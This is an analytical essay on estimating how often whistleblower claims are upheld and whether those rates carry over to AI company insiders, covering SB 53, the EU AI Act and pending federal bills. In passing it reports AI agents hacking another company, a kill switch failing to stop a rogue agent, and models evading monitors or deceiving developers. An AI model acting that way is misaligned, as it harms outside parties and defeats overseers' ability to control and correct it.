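This is a simple expected-value calculation and doesn't come from Bostrom and colleagues' paper. Suppose *B* is 20. A confidential report to a regulator, with *C* = 1, is worthwhile if *p* is above 4.8% (1 in 21). A public accusation, with *C* = 10, is worthwhile if *p* is above 33% (10 in 30). The values of *B* and *C* are invented, so the thresholds are only illustrative.

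| Who speaks | Chance that the claim is true | Report confidentially? | Go public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sole witness | 62.5% | Yes | Yes |
| At least two of 20 | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| At least one of 20 | 25% | Yes | No |
| Exactly one of 20, all free to speak | 0.3% | No | No |
| Exactly one of 20, fear silences true claims | 13% | Yes | No |
| Exactly one of 20, fear silences true and false claims | 40% | Yes | Yes |

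A discloser usually has to decide before she knows whether anyone else will speak. Bostrom and colleagues' reasoning suggests that she should decide as if nobody else will, because that is when her own decision matters most. That assumption is too strict if investigators need several witnesses, since her report could then be valuable even after a colleague has spoken.

She can also look for better evidence. To get from 13% to the 33% threshold for going public, she would need evidence about three times as likely to exist if her claim is true as if it is false. From 0.3%, it would have to be about 180 times as likely. An email ordering staff to falsify invoices might be enough, but another odd-looking invoice probably wouldn't. The evidence also has to be something her silent colleagues haven't seen, because otherwise their silence counts against it too.

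### Problems with the thresholds

The formula leaves out the harm to the discloser, who may face retaliation even if she is right. If we add a personal harm of 2, whether or not the claim is true, the threshold for a confidential report rises from 4.8% to 14%. Her risk of retaliation is hard to estimate. At least 57% of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker suffered it, but they were famous. Fafo puts the figure at between 12% and 25% in Norwegian surveys.

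A true report may also achieve nothing. Four in ten whistleblowers in the 2018 survey said reporting had helped to put things right, according to Fafo. If a true report has a 40% chance of producing the benefit, *B* falls from 20 to 8 and the threshold for a confidential report rises to 11%. Counting the harm to the discloser as well raises it to 33%, the same as the original threshold for going public.

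Some people will object to weighing these benefits and harms on one scale. Exposing a fraud may benefit thousands of customers, while a false accusation harms one innocent manager. A person who thinks he has a right not to be accused on weak evidence won't accept that a large enough benefit to others makes the accusation fair. Including his suffering in *C* doesn't settle that disagreement.

Low thresholds can also overload investigators. If everyone whose claim had a 4.8% chance of being true reported it, investigators would receive 20 false reports for each true one. They might not have time to check any of them properly, in which case *C* would no longer be 1.

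The most awkward problem is that the discloser has to estimate *p* herself. If she is the one person in 20 who misread the evidence, she will probably put her chance of being right far too high, and the formula will then favor disclosure. Asking a colleague who saw the same records would help, particularly if she can find out whether he is unconvinced or just afraid. Few people seem to do this. In Fafo's 2018 survey, 65% of the Norwegian workers who sought advice after coming across wrongdoing asked a manager, and only 7% asked colleagues.

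## Do these rates carry over to claims about AI safety?

Some of the rates carry over reasonably well to claims that an AI company broke a rule or hid an incident, but none can show how often insiders are right when they predict that AI will become dangerous. California's first official statistics on reports by AI company employees are due on 1 January 2027. For now, any base rate for such reports has to come from another field.

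The table matches four kinds of AI claim with the closest evidence from other industries.

| What the insider claims | Nearest evidence | Share upheld there |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke a law or its own published commitment | Product-safety and other compliance reports inside companies | 69% for product safety, 44% for the median company overall |
| The company hid an incident or misreported a test | Health and safety reports inside companies; concerns about nuclear reactors | 64%; 22% |
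| The company retaliated or imposed unlawful secrecy terms | Retaliation complaints | 16% inside companies; 25% at OSHA, nearly all settlements |
| An AI system will become dangerous | None | None |

The company figures are shares of decided reports in NAVEX's data for 2025. The reactor figure is the NRC's average for 2020 to 2024, and the OSHA figure covers determinations from fiscal 2018 to 2023.

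One person may make several of these claims at once. An engineer might say that a model failed a safety test, that her company released it anyway in breach of its own policy, that the model will one day help somebody build a weapon, and that her manager fired her for objecting. Investigators could check the test and the policy within weeks. They might never establish the manager's motive, and nobody could yet confirm the prediction about the weapon.

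### Broken rules and broken promises

If a company promises to test every model for a certain danger before release, an investigator can compare the promise with the test records and the release date. Some of these promises now have legal force under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

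Insiders' objections don't always fit a written rule. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive at OpenAI who opposed a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI fired her within weeks, in January 2026, saying she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The dispute over why she was fired doesn't settle whether the product was unsafe.

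The 69% rate would be a fair starting point for her claim if she meant that the product had a defect investigators could demonstrate. It is probably too high if she meant that OpenAI was accepting too much risk to children, because no test record could settle how much risk is too much.

### Hidden incidents and misreported tests

Recent AI incidents have left detailed records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked the software company Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the hack. Their report described the scale of the attack and how the agents misbehaved, although they called their investigation "brief".

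David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned and published an essay about the company in October 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face hack and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. The outside investigation had already confirmed the hack, and the hack was public by then, so the fact that he was right about it is only weak evidence of how often insiders are right when they allege a cover-up.

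Someone who alleges a cover-up claims both that an incident happened and that the company should have reported it. California's SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it defines the term narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers would not automatically qualify. An employee who correctly reported that her company had kept such a break-in quiet could therefore still have her claim rejected, because the company may not have been required to report it.

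### Retaliation and secrecy terms

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say it punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked for that access to be removed once she no longer needed it.

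OpenAI denies retaliating. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that all three had broken its policies more than once. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as describing a "breach of trust". News reports from 9 October mention no official finding.

This is an ordinary retaliation dispute in most respects. The employer has given a reason, the workers call it a pretext, and whether they were retaliated against depends on the employer's motive. The low rates for retaliation complaints therefore seem to indicate fairly well how often an investigator would uphold a claim like theirs, but they are poor evidence of whether the claim is true.

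The law may also make such a claim harder to win. SB 53 protects certain employees who take their concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. METR is a nonprofit and isn't on that list, so Korbak might have no claim under those provisions even if OpenAI did fire him for what he told METR.

Claims about secrecy terms are much easier to check, because investigators can read the contract to see whether the term exists. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Investigators still have to decide whether a term like this is unlawful, but the rates for retaliation complaints are probably far too low to use as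 estimates for claims about secrecy terms.

### Forecasts of danger

When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* also quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, who puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Anthropic later warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity within the next decade.

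No investigator can yet substantiate any of these forecasts, and critics call them unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them. This is a reasonable objection to treating them like reports of wrongdoing, but not a reason to ignore them. If an engineer forecasts that a dam has a 10% chance of failing next year, the dam's survival wouldn't refute her, and a sensible owner would still want to hear the forecast. We could judge her forecasts by checking whether about a tenth of the dams she rated at 10% had failed. There is no such record for forecasts of human extinction, and nobody would survive an extinction to record it.

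A forecast may still contain claims that people can check. If a researcher predicts disaster because a new model evaded its monitors in testing, investigators can check whether it did. Confirming the test result would make her forecast more credible but wouldn't prove it. The chance of disaster also doesn't have to be high to justify a confidential report, because the threshold for disclosure falls as the possible harm grows.

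### What California law protects

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its rules apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI met the revenue test.

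Any employee of these companies can report a breach of the law, including a failure to follow the company's framework or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger and nobody has broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this group probably includes most people who work on safety, but a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

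The danger must also be very large. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A warning that a model might kill 40 people could be correct and still not meet the definition.

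An employee who alleges retaliation must meet the same causation test as under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the easiest that OSHA applies. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Lawsuits are a bigger deterrent, since employees can claim damages and legal fees.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the discloser every month, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

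The final law is narrower than earlier drafts. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, adds that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for protection.

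### European and federal channels

Article 87 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies the whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. People in Europe who work for AI companies should therefore benefit from the rule that makes an employer justify its treatment of a worker who has reported. This protection covers reports under the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, opened its reporting tool eight months before that date, so the tool's first users did not have this protection.

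The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language from people with a professional connection to an AI provider, including contractors and shareholders. Staff can send follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which should help them confirm more anonymous reports. The tool's page gives no count of the reports received. The AI Office's separate complaints channel, described in the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, requires people to identify themselves. If the office publishes one total for both channels, the figure will mix reports from insiders with complaints from members of the public.

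The AI Act, in the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system or model on the market. Insiders may know most about this stage. An employee who reports a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model may therefore be reporting something that does not breach the Act.

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but that it was still pending in November. The bill would cover current and former employees and, unlike SB 53, independent contractors. They could report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses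 that might let outsiders steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would require large developers to protect whistleblowers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a representative was still rewriting another bill on the most advanced models at the start of December. Some states have acted sooner. Tam's *United States* mentions a Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

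### What California's first figures will cover

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the Attorney General's first annual report on AI whistleblowers as due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must report on critical safety incidents on the same schedule.

Neither report has to include a substantiation rate. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to provide "anonymized and aggregated information" about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed, but not to count how many were right. The Attorney General's total will also leave out reports that employees made only to their company or to a federal authority, and reports of lawbreaking from staff who aren't covered employees.

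The numbers will probably be small too, because few companies are covered. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, and even a breakdown by subject might do that if only three people had reported. If the office did publish that one of three claims was correct, that 33% would be nearly useless as a base rate.

### The case for borrowing a rate

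At an AI company, as elsewhere, an insider's accuracy depends largely on whether she understood what she saw, and an investigator's ability to confirm her claim depends on records and on the employer's cooperation. A developer that finds a serious flaw the week before a launch has much the same reasons to play it down as a carmaker or drug company would. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. If so, AI companies are behaving much as companies in other industries do.

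Investigators would also look at familiar kinds of evidence, such as emails, contracts, test results and access logs. They may find more of it at an AI company than at a factory, because software often records its own activity.

AI insiders also have the usual reasons to stay silent. Kokotajlo risked a fortune, and Wang says the message to her former colleagues is that they "could be next". These reasons should discourage people with weak evidence from coming forward, as the cost of a lawsuit discourages weak qui tam suits. The employees SB 53 covers are specialists in the risks they report, which could make them more accurate than the average caller to a company hotline.

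Someone who refuses to borrow a rate will probably rely on whichever case she remembers best, which isn't a neutral starting point either. She will trust disclosers too much if that case is Madoff, or too little if it is a colleague who made a baseless accusation. The 44% figure at least comes from thousands of organisations.

### The case against

To substantiate a report, investigators need facts they can observe, a standard to compare them with, and the expertise to make the comparison. For many AI safety claims, they have none of these.

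In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter about the lack of standards. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. SB 53 has filled only part of this gap. Many of the commitments AI companies have made since the letter are voluntary, so a company can withdraw them before anyone accuses it of breaking them.

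AI safety claims also have no experienced judge. The NRC can send inspectors who know what a safe reactor looks like, but the Institute for Law & AI says California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services still need access to specialised expertise. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

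Even good experts might disagree. Robinson thinks OpenAI releases models without enough care, while OpenAI says it holds models back when it can't manage them safely. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing development of the most advanced AI, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called his concerns a "distraction". To choose between such views, an investigator would have to take a side in a scientific dispute, which is quite different from finding a missing invoice.

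Agreement among insiders may add little evidence that a warning is correct. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) report in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that a senior colleague publicly backed Coxon's warning, and more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for a slowdown. But many of these people have read the same research and worked on similar systems, and those who worry about AI may be especially likely to choose jobs in AI safety. They could therefore agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

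Finally, the worst harms from AI haven't happened. Baker Botts notes that the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies have so far caused neither widespread deaths nor more than $1 billion in damage. People in nuclear engineering and aviation, the industries Robinson wants AI companies to learn from, found out which warnings to take seriously through accidents that killed thousands.

We don't know whether these rates are too high or too low for AI safety claims. Weak standards and inexperienced authorities would lower the share of claims that investigators confirm, even if insiders were usually right. Insiders' shared assumptions could make them wrong more often, but their expertise could make them right more often.

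The objections are much stronger for forecasts than for factual claims. An investigator can find out whether somebody altered a test result, or whether a company released a model before finishing the tests it had promised, without a settled theory of AI risk. The rates for safety reports are a reasonable starting point for claims like these, but they are much less reliable when the investigator has to judge how dangerous a model is.

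### How much weight should a borrowed rate have?

Suppose, in an invented example, that we start with the 44% rate and then learn that investigators have confirmed five of the first six AI claims they decided. We could keep the 44%, switch to 83% (five out of six), or choose something in between. A standard method is to treat the borrowed rate as if it came from a certain number of earlier AI cases. If we pretend that there were *w* earlier cases, of which *c* proved right, and then see *k* of *n* new claims confirmed, the new estimate is

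(*c* + *k*) / (*w* + *n*)

If the borrowed rate counts as nine cases, four of them confirmed, the estimate rises from 44% to 60% (9 out of 15). If it counts as 90 cases, 40 of them confirmed, the estimate rises only to 47% (45 out of 96).

| Weight of the borrowed 44% | After 5 of 6 confirmed | After 50 of 60 confirmed | After 500 of 600 confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cases | 60% | 78% | 83% |
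| 90 cases | 47% | 60% | 78% |

Two people can therefore accept the same 44% and the same six results but end up 13 points apart because they chose different weights, which reflect how closely each thinks AI claims resemble ordinary ones. After 60 claims the gap would be 18 points, and they would need several hundred claims to come close to agreeing. With so few companies under SB 53, that could take decades.

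One way to choose the weight is to look at how much ordinary companies differ. In NAVEX's data for 2025, the middle half of organisations confirmed between 28% and 62% of reports. If an AI company is just another organisation from that population, the borrowed rate should count as only about four cases, based on fitting a beta distribution (a standard curve for proportions) to that range. Five confirmed claims out of six would then move the estimate to 68%. Giving the rate a weight of 90 cases amounts to claiming that the true rate for AI claims is almost certainly within about ten points of 44%, although ordinary companies vary far more than that.

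Four may be a little low, because some of the variation among NAVEX's clients comes from chance at organisations with few reports. Or it may be too high, because AI companies could differ from ordinary companies more than ordinary companies differ from each other.

The six new claims need as much scrutiny as the weight. If we heard of them because journalists covered them, they are probably stronger than a typical report and should count for less. They should also be the same kind of claim as the one we want to judge. Five confirmed complaints about secrecy terms would be good evidence about a sixth, but they should hardly change our estimate of whether Coxon is right about the end of the decade.
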